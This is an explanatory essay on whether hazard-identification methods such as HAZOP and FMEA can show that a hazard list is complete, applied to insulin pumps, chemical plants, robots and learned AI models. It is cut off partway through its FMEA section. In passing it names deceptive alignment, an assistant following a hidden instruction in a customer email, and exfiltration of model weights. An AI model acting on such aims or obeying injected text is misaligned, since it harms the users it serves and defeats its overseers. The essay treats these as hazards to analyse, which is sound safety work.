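# Can a good process show that all the hazards have been found? Hazard identification and learned AI models

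## Why is the completeness of a hazard list argued from the process that made it?

Hazard identification is the work of finding and listing a system's hazards, which are states or behaviours that can end in harm under some foreseeable circumstances. Examples are a reactor vessel above its design pressure and a medical pump that delivers too much of a drug. Engineers draw up the list before they estimate how large each risk is or decide what to do about it, and most of their later safety work refers back to it. They design, test and monitor controls for the hazards on the list, so a hazard that is missing from it gets a control only by luck.

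In many industries, the hazard list becomes part of a safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the method has since spread to cars, health care, high-rise buildings and, from about 2024, the most capable AI models.

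The usual argument supports its top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, by claiming that each hazard on a list is under control and giving evidence for each one. Let R be the set of hazards that the system really has and L the set of hazards on the list. The evidence supports "every member of L is under control", but the top claim needs "every member of R is under control". Getting from the first to the second requires the claim of completeness, which is that no relevant hazard is missing from the list (R ⊆ L).

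Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, writes out such an argument for an imaginary control system. His first three claims are that hazard H1 has been eliminated, that the probability of H2 is below one in a million per year, and that the probability of H3 is below one in a thousand per year. He has to add a fourth, "The only system hazards are H1, H2, and H3". The evidence for H1 is formal verification, a mathematical proof about the design. For H2 and H3 it is fault-tree analysis, which calculates the chance of a failure from the chances of its causes. The only evidence that there are no other hazards is a description of the team's hazard analysis, with some discussion of why its method should find everything. Unlike formal verification and fault-tree analysis, which study the system, this description reports what the team did.

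### An insulin pump with five listed hazards

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) uses a hypothetical insulin pump to show where this dependence arises. The example's top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the argument for it addresses five hazards: low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia), high blood sugar (hyperglycaemia), electric shock, infection, and allergic reaction to the pump's materials.

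Hawkins and colleagues surround these claims with what they call context: the design documents, the list of credible hazards, the details of patients and usage environments, and the definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use". Anyone who uses one of these items in an argument is asserting that it is right for the purpose. They mark each assertion with an "assurance claim point", where a reader may ask why anyone should believe it. The point attached to the hazard list, labelled ACP.A2, requires sufficient confidence that the list is complete and correct. They note that leaving out a hazard might invalidate the safety claim.

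They keep the answers to such questions out of the safety argument proper and put them in a separate confidence argument. Everything in the safety argument has to bear directly on how a hazard arises and how the system controls it. The confidence argument gives the reasons for trusting the claims, the context and the evidence. Their motive was practical, since authors who mix the two tend to write long, rambling cases in which neither they nor the reviewers can see what is missing. For each assertion, the confidence argument must persuade a sceptical audience of three things:

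- there are grounds for believing the assertion;
- the author has identified the remaining gaps in knowledge (which they call assurance deficits);
- those gaps are too small to cause concern.

Hawkins and colleagues work this scheme out for the pump's design documents but not for the hazard list. Their worked case still helps to show why the hazard list is harder. One possible gap is that a commercial word processor may have corrupted the design file. They answer that there are no field reports of such defects, and that testing the finished pump would expose a mismatch between the document and the device, so this problem would not much weaken the rest of the argument.

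For the hazard list, a good track record for the analysts' method would serve as the first answer. The second answer is much weaker here, because engineers derive many of their tests from the list. For example, a tester who has never thought of an allergic reaction to the casing probably won't test for one.

Asking an author to identify the remaining gaps is also somewhat circular, because it requires another completeness claim, about gaps instead of hazards. Hawkins and colleagues ask only that authors identify the gaps as completely as practicable, and they accept that somebody must eventually judge that further effort is out of proportion to the risk. This seems reasonable, but it leaves open whether all the gaps have been found.

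Further down, the pump argument contains lists whose completeness is easier to check. To deal with excess insulin, Hawkins and colleagues go through the pump's three delivery modes: the continuous background (basal) infusion, the extra dose (bolus) for a meal or a correction, and priming. A reader can check the design for a fourth mode. They then divide bolus infusions into those the patient commanded and those the patient did not, which covers every case by logic alone. But they note that some pumps take commands over Bluetooth, and the definition may leave it unclear whether an infusion triggered by an attacker counts as commanded. Engineers have no design document or rule of logic that would show the overall list of hazards to be complete.

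### Evidence about the product and evidence about the process

Safety engineers distinguish product evidence from process evidence. Product evidence is about the system itself and includes test results, proofs about its code and its record in service. Process evidence is about how people produced something, including the method they followed, their qualifications and the reviews they held.

Many engineers distrust process evidence on its own. Some certification standards for software prescribe a development process, and critics object that such standards are rigid and hold back new methods. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, describe a "large inductive gap" between assurance of the software process and the integrity of the software, and propose to narrow it with an explicit argument from product evidence. Process evidence still has a role in such an argument, because a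 test report is of little use if the testers ran the wrong version. A careful author therefore ties each claim about the process to the piece of product evidence it supports.

Product evidence mostly cannot show that a hazard list is complete, because it supports claims that somebody has already stated, such as that a valve closes within two seconds or that a piece of code never divides by zero. If nobody thought of a hazard, nobody stated a claim about it, tested for it or recorded a result, so the project's files look the same as they would if the hazard did not exist.

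An accident, a near miss or a strange test result may show that the hazard list was too short. A long, uneventful service record makes large omissions less likely, but it is only available after the decision to put the system into service, and it is poor evidence about rare events or new uses. Before release, the team therefore has to argue that the list is complete largely from how they made it.

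Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, reach the same conclusion by different reasoning. They object to argument steps that merely suggest their conclusions, and want steps to be deductive wherever possible, so that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are. They therefore put completeness inside the main argument, as a side-claim that the team has identified all the hazards and considered them both singly and in combination. (Rushby notes that his own earlier example fails on combinations.) To support the side-claim, they suggest evidence that a competent team diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. The step is then deductive, and the remaining doubt is whether diligence and competence are enough to support a claim about all hazards.

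They also think a hazard analysis should be judged by the method's historical record, the rational justification for the method, and how diligently the team applied it, not by the number of hazards found. Diligence is the easiest of these for a project to document, but the historical record probably matters most, because without some knowledge of what the method missed elsewhere, we can infer little from careful work about how many hazards are still missing.

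*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse. The fragment has seven components, which are treated as independent and must all hold. Reaching 95% confidence in the overall claim takes about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. In an argument over hazards, the completeness of the list is one such component. If a reviewer is 80% sure that the list is complete and certain of everything else, the argument supports no more than 80% confidence overall. The system may be safer than that, because a control designed for one hazard sometimes catches another that nobody listed, but the argument gives no reason to expect this.

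### Coverage and completeness

A diligent team can document coverage, the claim that it examined every item in its method's search pattern, but this is weaker than completeness. The insulin pump example shows the difference.

Suppose a team asks what would happen if, in each of the pump's three delivery modes, the pump delivered no insulin, too much, too little, or the right amount too late. The team discusses all twelve combinations of mode and question and records this in the minutes, so coverage is 12 out of 12. The team has found several routes to low blood sugar and to high blood sugar, but none of the combinations points to electric shock, infection or an allergic reaction. It has therefore found two of Hawkins and colleagues' five hazards.

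As fractions:

- coverage = items examined ÷ items in the search pattern
- completeness = relevant hazards on the list ÷ all relevant hazards

The total number of relevant hazards is unknown, unlike the two numbers in the coverage fraction, which anyone can count. The example gives "two out of five" only because it uses someone else's longer list as the total, and that list may also be incomplete.

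A team can miss a hazard through a blind spot in its method, when the search pattern never reaches the hazard, or through an oversight, when the team reaches the right item but fails to see what would follow. More care helps with oversights but not with blind spots, which a wider pattern may help with. For example, if the team also asks what would happen if the pump delivered something other than insulin, somebody might think of contamination, and then of infection. But the wider pattern also has limits, and the minutes do not show what lies beyond them. Parnas (2011), a software engineer, similarly argues that an assessor can certify that a software review process was correct, but not that the reviewers found all the errors.

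### From "done well" to "little was missed"

Engineers use several systematic techniques to identify hazards. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team combines guidewords such as "no" or "more" with system parameters to find departures from what the designers intended. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways in which each component can fail and trace the effects. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts model which people or components control which parts of the system, and look for commands that are unsafe in some context.

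A systematic method is one of six supports that engineers offer for the claim that a hazard list is complete. In each case, they infer from the quality of the work that little was missed. Each inference needs a further premise that they cannot establish from the record of the work.

| Support | The inference | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic method | The team put every prompt to every part of the system, so few hazards escaped | The prompts reach most of the ways in which this kind of system causes harm |
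| Checklists | The team compared the system with hazards known from earlier systems, so it missed no familiar kind | The new system resembles the old ones, and people recorded the old hazards properly |
| Competence and independence | Skilled analysts searched, and people with no stake in the design checked them, so somebody would have noticed | Skill improves the search, and the outsiders do not share the insiders' assumptions |
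| Diversity of techniques | A missing hazard would have had to escape several different searches | The techniques miss different hazards |
| Hazard log | The team recorded hazards, causes and controls as they came to light, so the list caught up with early omissions | Discoveries reach the log before they reach the public |
| Compliance with a standard | The work met requirements that an industry drew from experience, so it was as thorough as work that succeeded before | The requirements lead to good lists, and they suit this system |

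The supports can also fail together. Hawkins and colleagues advise authors to check whether several lines of argument share the same underlying gap. This can easily happen in hazard identification, where the same few people may choose the technique, fill in the checklist and keep the log, all relying on the same understanding of the system. Barrett and colleagues consider blind spots among AI developers inevitable, so they want challengers from outside the company whose explicit task is to find flaws in the safety case.

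Several of the reasons for believing a hazard list is complete are weaker when the system is novel. Rushby observes that early assurance methods grew out of accident investigations and did nothing to anticipate new ways of going wrong, and that later guidelines still codify experience with previous systems. This reliance on past experience matters more as systems become less like their predecessors.

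People may also follow the process without seriously looking for hazards. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists confirmation bias, assurance after the fact and safety cases as a paperwork exercise among the weaknesses of current practice, and wants safety case authors to look for ways in which the system may not be safe. Process evidence seems especially vulnerable to perfunctory work, because the minutes and signatures from a perfunctory meeting look much like those from a thorough one.

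### What changes with a learned model

Engineers developed most of these supports for systems designed part by part. Developers of a learned model instead start with a program that has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and run a training procedure that changes those values over many rounds of data until the outputs score well on some measure. Nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows, and engineers cannot simply read them off the parameters as they would read a circuit diagram. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and Barrett and colleagues describe them as mainly very large neural networks, which are layered webs of simple calculations. Their behaviour is open-ended, because a user can type almost anything, the model can produce almost any text in reply, and its output can be an action where developers connect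 it to other software. The same model may draft a contract, tutor a child and write code. Developers learn some of what it can do only by testing it after training, and users discover more. An analyst can apply a search pattern to each of the pump's three delivery modes in turn, but has no such list of functions for a frontier model.

There is no settled view of what a complete list would have to contain. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes regulatory frameworks that cover a model's capabilities (what it can do), propensities (what it tends to do), affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do) and other sources of risk, such as its configuration and context. Many companies' own frameworks deal mainly with capabilities and propensities. A company could search those two categories thoroughly and barely examine the others.

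People also disagree about which harms count. Feakins and colleagues quote a definition of catastrophic harm that starts at billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths. They contrast it with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which could amplify bias or cause psychological harm far below that threshold. A list that includes every hazard under the narrow definition might still omit many under a broader one.

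Feakins and colleagues also draw a template of a safety argument for a frontier model. It lists two hazardous events, followed by "etc": output relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. They sketch controls and evidence for both events, from development to monitoring after release. They also place an item next to the list for confidence in the completeness and relevance of the hazardous behaviours, but leave it undeveloped. This item is in the same position as ACP.A2 in the insulin pump argument.

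To fill in that item, a developer would need a process worth describing. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reviews the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and finds that they mention workshops, exercises with experts and internal discussions, but describe no systematic method of identifying hazards. Skilled people in a workshop may well find many hazards. But without a stated search pattern, an outsider can't check what the search covered, and the case for completeness depends almost entirely on who took part.

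## What do HAZOP guidewords cover, and what must be known about the system first?

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) follows a search pattern that anyone can write down and count, so it is a good case for judging what full coverage is worth. Engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain devised the method for chemical plants in the 1960s, according to *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026). H. G. Lawley published an account of it in 1974, and an international standard, IEC 61882, now sets out the procedure. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, call the method a cornerstone of the hazard analyses that American and European rules require for process plants.

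HAZOP analysts look for hazards indirectly, by searching for departures from the design intent, which is what the designers meant each part of the system to do. *Dynamic risk assessment of hospital oxygen supply system by HAZOP* states the underlying principle that a system is safe while all its process parameters stay in their designed ranges.

### A small plant with 84 cells

Suppose a plant pumps a liquid from a storage tank into a stirred reactor, cools the reactor with a water jacket, and sends the product to a second tank. A team of engineers and operators would proceed as follows:

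1. They divide the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing of its pipes, vessels, valves and instruments, into sections called nodes. Here the nodes are the feed line, the reactor and the product line.
2. For each node they list the parameters that describe its operation (flow, temperature, pressure and composition) and note the intended value of each.
3. They combine every parameter with every guideword to get possible deviations, such as "more temperature" in the reactor.
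4. For each deviation that makes sense, they look for causes, consequences and existing safeguards.
5. If the safeguards seem too weak, they record an action for somebody to carry out.

The seven basic guidewords have fixed meanings, which the team interprets for its own plant.

| Guideword | Meaning | A deviation in this plant |
|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing of what the designers intended happens | The feed pump stops and no liquid arrives |
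| More | A quantity is too high | The reactor overheats because the cooling water has stopped |
| Less | A quantity is too low | A half-closed valve reduces the feed |
| As well as | The intended thing happens, with an addition | Water leaks from the jacket into the reactor |
| Part of | Only some of the intended thing happens | One of two ingredients is missing from the feed |
| Reverse | The opposite happens | Liquid flows from the reactor back to the storage tank |
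| Other than | Something quite different happens instead | A driver has filled the storage tank with the wrong chemical |

A possible cause of "reverse flow" in the feed line is that the pump stops while the reactor is under pressure. Reacting liquid could then enter the storage tank, which has no cooling. The existing safeguard is a one-way valve, and the team might ask for it to be tested every year.

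With 3 nodes, 4 parameters and 7 guidewords, the team has 3 × 4 × 7 = 84 cells to consider. Some cells, such as "reverse temperature", have no sensible meaning, and the team marks them as such. Others produce several entries, because a deviation can have many causes. Coverage is complete when the team has dealt with all 84 cells.

That figure depends on which guidewords the team chose. The list that *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) adapts from the standard has four more guidewords, for timing and order: early, late, before and after. With eleven guidewords there are 132 cells, and the same work on the same plant covers only 64% of them.

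### From full coverage to a complete list

To argue from a full table to a complete list of hazards, the team needs to show that every hazard corresponds to at least one cell, and that the team recognised it there. This takes five premises:

- the nodes together make up the whole system;
- the parameters include everything about each node that matters for safety;
- the guidewords express every way in which a parameter can depart from the intention;
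- harm arises only through such departures;
- the team saw what would follow from each one.

The premise about guidewords is the easiest to defend, but it is true almost by definition, because anything the other six miss falls under "other than". That guideword works in a chemical plant because it usually leaves few possibilities to check. The storage tank can only contain a wrong chemical that somebody brings to the site, so the team can go through the delivery records and consider each chemical.

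Plant engineers can use physics and chemistry to identify parameters that matter in a reactor, such as pressure and temperature. They may still leave something out, like static electricity. Guiochet notes that the whole study relies on the choice of parameters, and that no systematic method exists for adapting the guidewords to a new field.

The premise about nodes relies on the diagram. Pasman and Rogers report that Trevor Kletz, one of the ICI engineers present when the method began, warned that some dangerous conditions cannot be read from the diagram and come up only if someone on the team knows about them. Dividing a system also makes it harder to see how its parts affect one another. *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving*, which analyses a self-driving bus, criticises traditional HAZOP for giving no clear way to tell whether a risk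 in one software module will reach the modules downstream or whether they will correct it.

Each of the table's 84 cells holds one deviation, but deviations can also occur together, and there are 3,486 possible pairs. A team would therefore need much more than a full table to support Bloomfield and Rushby's side-claim that it has considered hazards both singly and in combination.

A plant can cause harm without departing from the design intention if the intention itself is mistaken. For example, if the designers chose a solvent without knowing that its vapour is poisonous, the plant can injure its workers while every parameter stays in range. A good team may notice this hazard, but the guidewords won't lead them to it, because they only prompt the team to consider departures from the intention.

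The last premise is about people. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and conclude that HAZOP does not guarantee completeness. Németh and Cameron (2018), in *Multi-level Failure, Causality and Hazard Insights via Knowledge Based Systems*, summarise the recurring problems, which include shallow analysis, teams with too little diversity and imagination, missing scenarios and initiating events, loss of focus in long studies, and poor assessment of how plant, people and procedures interact. Pasman and Rogers add that the sessions are so tiring that they are usually best limited to half a day at a time. The coverage figure would not reflect any of these problems.

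### Guidewords need a written intention

Guiochet's work on robots shows how much the prompts depend on what somebody has already written down. Because a robot that moves among people has no pipes to divide into nodes, he uses diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for describing software and systems. Some list the tasks the robot supports and the conditions for each, and others show the messages between the robot and its users.

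One of his robots is a motorised walking frame that helps frail patients to stand up, walk and sit down. The task "standing up" has nine conditions, such as "the robot is in front of the patient" and "the battery holds enough charge". Applying six guidewords to each condition gives 54 deviations. For example, applying "no" to "the robot is in front of the patient" means that the robot is out of position, so the patient may fall when trying to stand.

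In another project, on a mobile factory robot with an arm, the analyst left some guidewords unused. For example, the analyst could not apply "less than", in the sense of a message sent less often than intended, because the diagrams did not specify how often the robot should send any message.

Guiochet acknowledges that the method also has limits. It deals with hazards from the robot's tasks, so electrocution and explosion require other techniques, and its tables have no place for surrounding conditions such as poor light. He thinks it is impossible to prove formally that the guidewords suffice, but he judges them adequate for major hazards based on three projects.

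The written intention also has to match the real system. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses SHARD, a related method that applies guidewords to flows of information. The paper warns that an analysis can lose much of its value if the implementation differs from the design or from the analysts' understanding of it. A learned model has no drawing of its behaviour that engineers could check it against, as they can with a pipe.

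### Computer vision: guidewords for everything around the algorithm

In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied HAZOP to computer vision, where programs extract information from images. They wanted to know which difficult situations a set of test images should contain. Nobody can test every possible image, because the number of possible greyscale images of 640 by 480 pixels has about 740,000 digits.

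They instead modelled the path that information takes from a scene to a computer. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or fog, meets one or more objects and enters a camera, and an algorithm processes the result. Anything that loses information along the way counts as a hazard. They divided this path into seven "locations", the nodes of the analysis, and described them with 52 parameters. Applying 17 guidewords to each parameter gave 884 combinations. Nine experts spent a year on the work, according to a short account by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, and produced 947 entries.

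Many of these entries are specific enough to test. "No" combined with "texture" suggests a plain white wall, where a program can't match points between two pictures. A guideword for regular spacing, combined with the positions of objects, suggests a row of identical posts, which a program may mistake for one another.

For a trial, six experts went through the list for stereo vision, which estimates distance by comparing pictures from two cameras. They judged 289 entries relevant and 552 inapplicable, and could not decide on 106. Of three popular test sets, the richest contained 76 of the 289 hazards, or 26%. Zendel and colleagues then ran six stereo programs on the pictures. In every combination of program and test set, the error rate was higher in the areas that experts had marked as hazardous than in the pictures as a whole, by factors from 1.05 to 2.23. In patches of the same size at random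 positions, error rates were much the same as in whole pictures. (One test set lacked many of the correct answers, which made its results erratic.)

The trial is good evidence that guidewords can lead experts to real difficulties, but it could not detect hazards missing from the list. Zendel and colleagues did not consider the list final and planned to add lessons from testing and use. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, Zendel's later dissertation, has a checklist of more than 1,000 entries, so covering all 884 original combinations had not produced a complete list.

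The checklist is also less relevant to learned models than it may seem, because nearly all its detail concerns the six locations other than the algorithm. The programs in the trial were conventional, and *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) finds no quantitative analysis of deep-learning detectors in the trial or in a later extension to laser sensors. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) uses 954 entries from a version of the checklist to set reliability requirements for vision systems. It leaves out the entries on the algorithm because they concern changes to the program rather than to the images.

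### Where are the nodes in a learned model?

Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, do analyse the algorithm's internal workings. Their method, HILLS, divides a system into three levels and applies guidewords at each. Their example is an underwater vehicle that must find a dock and steer into it, using a neural network to locate objects in its camera images.

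| Level | Nodes in the example | A deviation | What the analysts recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | User, hardware, data transmission | No action | The vehicle follows an erratic path because a sensor briefly sends no data. Acoustic guidance would help |
| Development of the model | Data collection, labelling, preprocessing, settings for training, deployment, localisation | Wrong label | The model predicts poorly because people mislabelled images. A check of the labels would help |
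| Inside the model | Feature extraction, object detection | Wrong extraction | The model gives wrong outputs because of a wrong setting. Tools for explaining models may help to locate the fault |

The entry for the whole system is as concrete as one for a chemical plant. The labelling entry is also useful, because people label images according to instructions and a reviewer can check the labels against those instructions. But an engineer learns very little from the entry for the inside of the model, where "wrong extraction" leads to "wrong outputs".

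The reason seems to be the choice of nodes. Qi and colleagues define a node as an element that represents an operational function. In networks of up to five layers, they make each layer a node, and in larger ones they group layers into blocks. But a layer is a step in a calculation. Designers chose the type of calculation and its size, and training determined what the layer responds to. An analyst can write "extract features" as the intention, but nobody specified which features, so a guideword has nothing definite to modify.

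HILLS also adds guidewords, including "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed". "Perturbed" is a useful addition because it directs attention to attackers who tamper with data. "Wrong" adds little to the existing guideword "other than". Qi and colleagues aim to cover all potential hazards, but they acknowledge that the choice of guidewords is rather subjective. They use the underwater vehicle to illustrate the method and do not test what it misses.

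An analyst could instead divide a model by task, with one node for translation, another for medical questions and so on. *ARGOS* (2026), which covers robots that follow spoken or written instructions, argues that this approach fails once users can ask for anything. Existing automated methods of hazard analysis start from a fixed list of functions such as "navigate" and "lift", whereas the robot's behaviour is determined only when somebody gives it an instruction. The same objection applies to a chatbot, because a list of tasks can include only the uses that somebody has thought of.

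Each way of dividing a model into nodes therefore violates a different premise of HAZOP. Treating the whole model as one node covers all of it, but the intention for that node is far too broad. Layers also cover the whole model, but they have no intentions of their own. People can state intentions for tasks, but no list of tasks covers the whole model.

### Measuring the model before analysing it

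Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, avoided nodes altogether. They analysed Codex, an OpenAI language model that writes computer code from a description in ordinary English. Their approach resembles a system hazard analysis, in which analysts work through broad sources of hazard. They used six:

- applications of the model;
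- alignment, or how far its behaviour matches what users intend;
- system design;
- law and regulation;
- defence and security;
- economic and environmental effects.

They tested what Codex could do before looking for hazards. They concede that this order may look counter-intuitive, but explain that a traditional risk assessment assumes some knowledge of a system's capacities, limits and failure modes, and that nobody yet fully understood these for language models.

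Codex handled relations between two or three variables in a program but struggled with four or more, and it solved none of the problems in which several processes had to synchronise. Khlaaf and colleagues used these results in their risk ratings. One hazard in the sample table is that Codex lets malicious people build weapons or aerospace systems. They put it in the worst category of severity but rated it improbable, because Codex could do only small, tightly specified tasks. Later models are well past that limit, so the rating no longer holds. Khlaaf and colleagues anticipated this and called for continuous evaluation of the model's capabilities to check that hazard's controls.

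The Codex analysis identified harms that HAZOP would probably have missed, such as the loss of programming jobs and the exclusion of people in countries without access, because Codex can cause both while working as intended. But unlike a HAZOP table, the analysis has no cells to count, so a team can say that it discussed economic effects but not what fraction of them it examined.

More recent work borrows from HAZOP without claiming its full coverage argument. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) proposes "GPAI deviation classes" for general-purpose AI, meaning broad ways in which a model can cause failures in the products built on it. Some concerns do not fit these classes, such as the exfiltration of a model's weights (the learned values that make up the model), and the paper suggests treating them as particular risks. In other papers, such as *Can large language models automate the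 HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), language models are the analysts rather than the systems being analysed.

### Trying the guidewords on a general-purpose assistant

Suppose a team applies the seven basic guidewords to a general-purpose assistant. It treats the whole model as a single node and the content of a reply as the parameter, and writes the intention as "a correct, honest and safe reply to the user's request". It then looks for the guideword that best fits each of eight harms that people already worry about.

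| Harm | Closest guideword |
|---|---|
| Instructions that help someone to make a weapon | Other than |
| Flattery in place of a frank answer | Other than |
| Code that looks right but does a different job | Other than |
| A pretence of sharing the developers' aims | Other than |
| Code that works but contains a security flaw | As well as |
| Code that works only for some groups of users | Part of |
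| Encouragement of suicide when someone asks for help | Reverse |
| A correct reply that leads the user to stop checking later ones | None |

Four of the eight harms fit only under "other than". The next three also fit there if the team takes its broad intention literally, since a reply that contains a security flaw is other than a safe one. The last harm involves no deviation in the reply. Another team might sort a few of these differently, and eight harms picked by hand are not a fair sample. "No", "more" and "less" suggest refusals, rambling answers and missing warnings, which can matter a great deal in an emergency but are a small part of what people fear from these systems.

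The exercise also makes the guidewords look more useful than they are, because it starts from known harms and matches them to guidewords. In a real HAZOP, the team would have to start from "a reply other than the intended one" and think of flattery, which is no easier than thinking of it without the guideword.

"Other than" can be a useful guideword. In Guiochet's factory robot project, it accounted for 95 of the 179 deviations of task conditions that the analyst found meaningful, more than any other guideword. But he had defined it exactly for these conditions, to mean that the robot takes a condition to be true when it is false, or the reverse. The analyst then has only two cases to examine for a condition such as "the battery holds enough charge", whereas "other than" applied to the assistant's reply covers every other text the model could produce.

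Zendel and colleagues could group a vast number of possible images because physics describes how light, surfaces and lenses produce a picture, and information can get lost in identifiable ways at each stage. For text, the main obstacle is the lack of a comparable theory of how a reply causes harm, rather than the number of possible texts. Such a theory would have to cover the reader and the reader's circumstances as well as the text.

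The team could sensibly split "other than" into false replies, dangerous ones, biased ones, flattering ones and so on. The deviation classes for general-purpose AI are a step in this direction. But the categories would come from what people already know about harmful replies, so they would give no more evidence of completeness than a checklist does. If the team doesn't split the cell, it can write "harmful reply" in it, add a content filter as the safeguard and report full coverage without having narrowed the search.

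*A framework for synthesis of safety justification for digitally enabled healthcare services* notes that strict deviation analysis usually requires a well-defined model of the system, which does not always match how clinical services are documented, and suggests evaluating the guidewords' relevance before using them. A team could take a similar, more modest approach with an assistant and use the guidewords to start a discussion, but it would have to give up the claim that a full table shows much about what is missing.

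### The interfaces that people designed

Guidewords remain useful where engineers have specified what should happen. This includes the human-written software through which an assistant acts in the world, such as the tools it can call, permissions, approval steps, time limits and logs. It also includes conventional control systems. The 2026 hydropower analysis, for example, applies guidewords to the control system of a dam's spillway gate, where they can describe deviations in sensor readings, control signals and machinery responses.

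Suppose a shop lets an assistant pay refunds through a payment service, and a member of staff has to approve any refund above £100. The refund request is a message with a sender, a recipient, an amount and a condition, so Guiochet's guidewords for messages apply with little change. He has 29 prompts for each message, covering order, timing, sender and recipient, conditions, and contents. A few of them already suggest useful tests:

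- "before": the assistant sends the refund before the approval arrives;
- "more than": it sends the same refund twice;
- "other than", for the recipient: the money goes to another customer;
- "other than", for the condition: the system treats an unapproved refund as approved;
- "more", for the contents: the amount is higher than the customer paid.

Here the cells do narrow the search, because each deviation has a definite test and the shop can build a control for it into the payment service, such as a refusal to pay the same order twice. These controls work whether the assistant misread the request, followed a hidden instruction in a customer's email or had some aim of its own. The team can do this analysis without knowing how the model works, but it must know every route by which the model can reach the payment service. If the assistant can also edit the customer database, an analysis of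 refund messages will not cover those edits.

The team also has to know what is on the other side of each interface. If a second copy of the same model approves the refunds instead of a person, the same weakness may affect both copies. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* raises this concern about risk controls that developers build by adapting the underlying model, such as by further training. Customers who want to check for shared weaknesses often lack the information they need. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) finds that customers would benefit from component safety cases for general-purpose models to use in their own safety arguments, but that frontier developers do not currently make these available.

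The benefit shrinks as the interface gets wider. An amount of money has a natural "more" and "less", and the shop knows the correct value. If the tool accepts free text, as an email tool or a command line does, most of what can go wrong is in the text itself. The team will still find emails that the assistant sends twice, too early or to the wrong person by using Guiochet's prompts, but for the contents of the emails it again has only "other than". Designers can avoid some of this by giving the model narrow tools, such as one that sends any of six standard letters. The hazard analysis then becomes more informative because the system can do less.

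## Can the failure modes of a neural network be listed component by component?

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of a system's parts and works upwards from each part's possible failures to their effects. *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* (Fakhravar, 2020) traces the method to a US military standard of 1949. NASA later used it on the Apollo programme, and Ford took it up in the 1970s.

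FMEA has one clear advantage over HAZOP for showing that a list is complete. A HAZOP team has to decide how to divide a plant into nodes, whereas the maker of a physical product already has a parts list, because it needed one to buy the parts.

### Two resistors in the insulin pump

Suppose the insulin pump checks its battery using two equal resistors connected in series across the battery's terminals. A controller measures the voltage at the point between the resistors, doubles it, and sounds an alarm if the result is too low.

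Each resistor's only function is to keep a certain resistance. It can fail by not conducting (open), letting current through freely (short), or changing to some other resistance (drift). In the table, the "upper" resistor is the one on the battery's positive side.

| Failure | Battery voltage according to the controller | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Upper resistor open, or lower resistor shorted | Zero | A false alarm |
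| Upper resistor shorted, or lower resistor open | Twice the real value | No alarm, so the pump stops without warning and the patient's blood sugar rises |
| Either resistor drifts | Somewhat too high or too low | A late or early alarm |

The analysts then rank the failures. They rate how severe the effect is, how often the cause occurs and how hard the failure is to detect, then multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number, as *Knowledge graph enhanced retrieval-augmented generation for failure mode and effects analysis* (Bahr, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) formally defines it. With scales from 1 to 10, as in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), the missing alarm might score 8 × 2 × 9 = 144 and the false alarm 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. Fakhravar notes that quite different risks can end up with the same number. Ranking also doesn't make the list more complete, since it only orders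 the failures that somebody has already listed.

There are two reasons to think that the list for a resistor is nearly exhaustive. Resistance is a single quantity, so open, short and drift between them cover every wrong value. Manufacturers have also made resistors in much the same ways for decades, so engineers can compare their list with catalogues of failures in the field. (It is only "nearly" exhaustive because, for example, an overheated resistor can start a fire.)

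To get from a complete list of component failures to a complete list of hazards, the team needs two more premises:

- each component has a function of its own, so that analysts can tell when it has failed;
- the system's hazards come from component failures.

Even the pump does not fully satisfy the premise about hazards, because a patient can have an allergic reaction to the casing while every part works. Analysts also usually consider one failure at a time, so they can miss hazards caused by combinations of failures, as in HAZOP.

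### From chips to single weights

FMEA works about as well for the ordinary electronics that run a neural network as it does for the pump. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) applies it to the cameras that supply images to a self-driving car. Someone specified what the camera should deliver, so the FMEA table can include a row for a cracked lens, just as it can for an open resistor.

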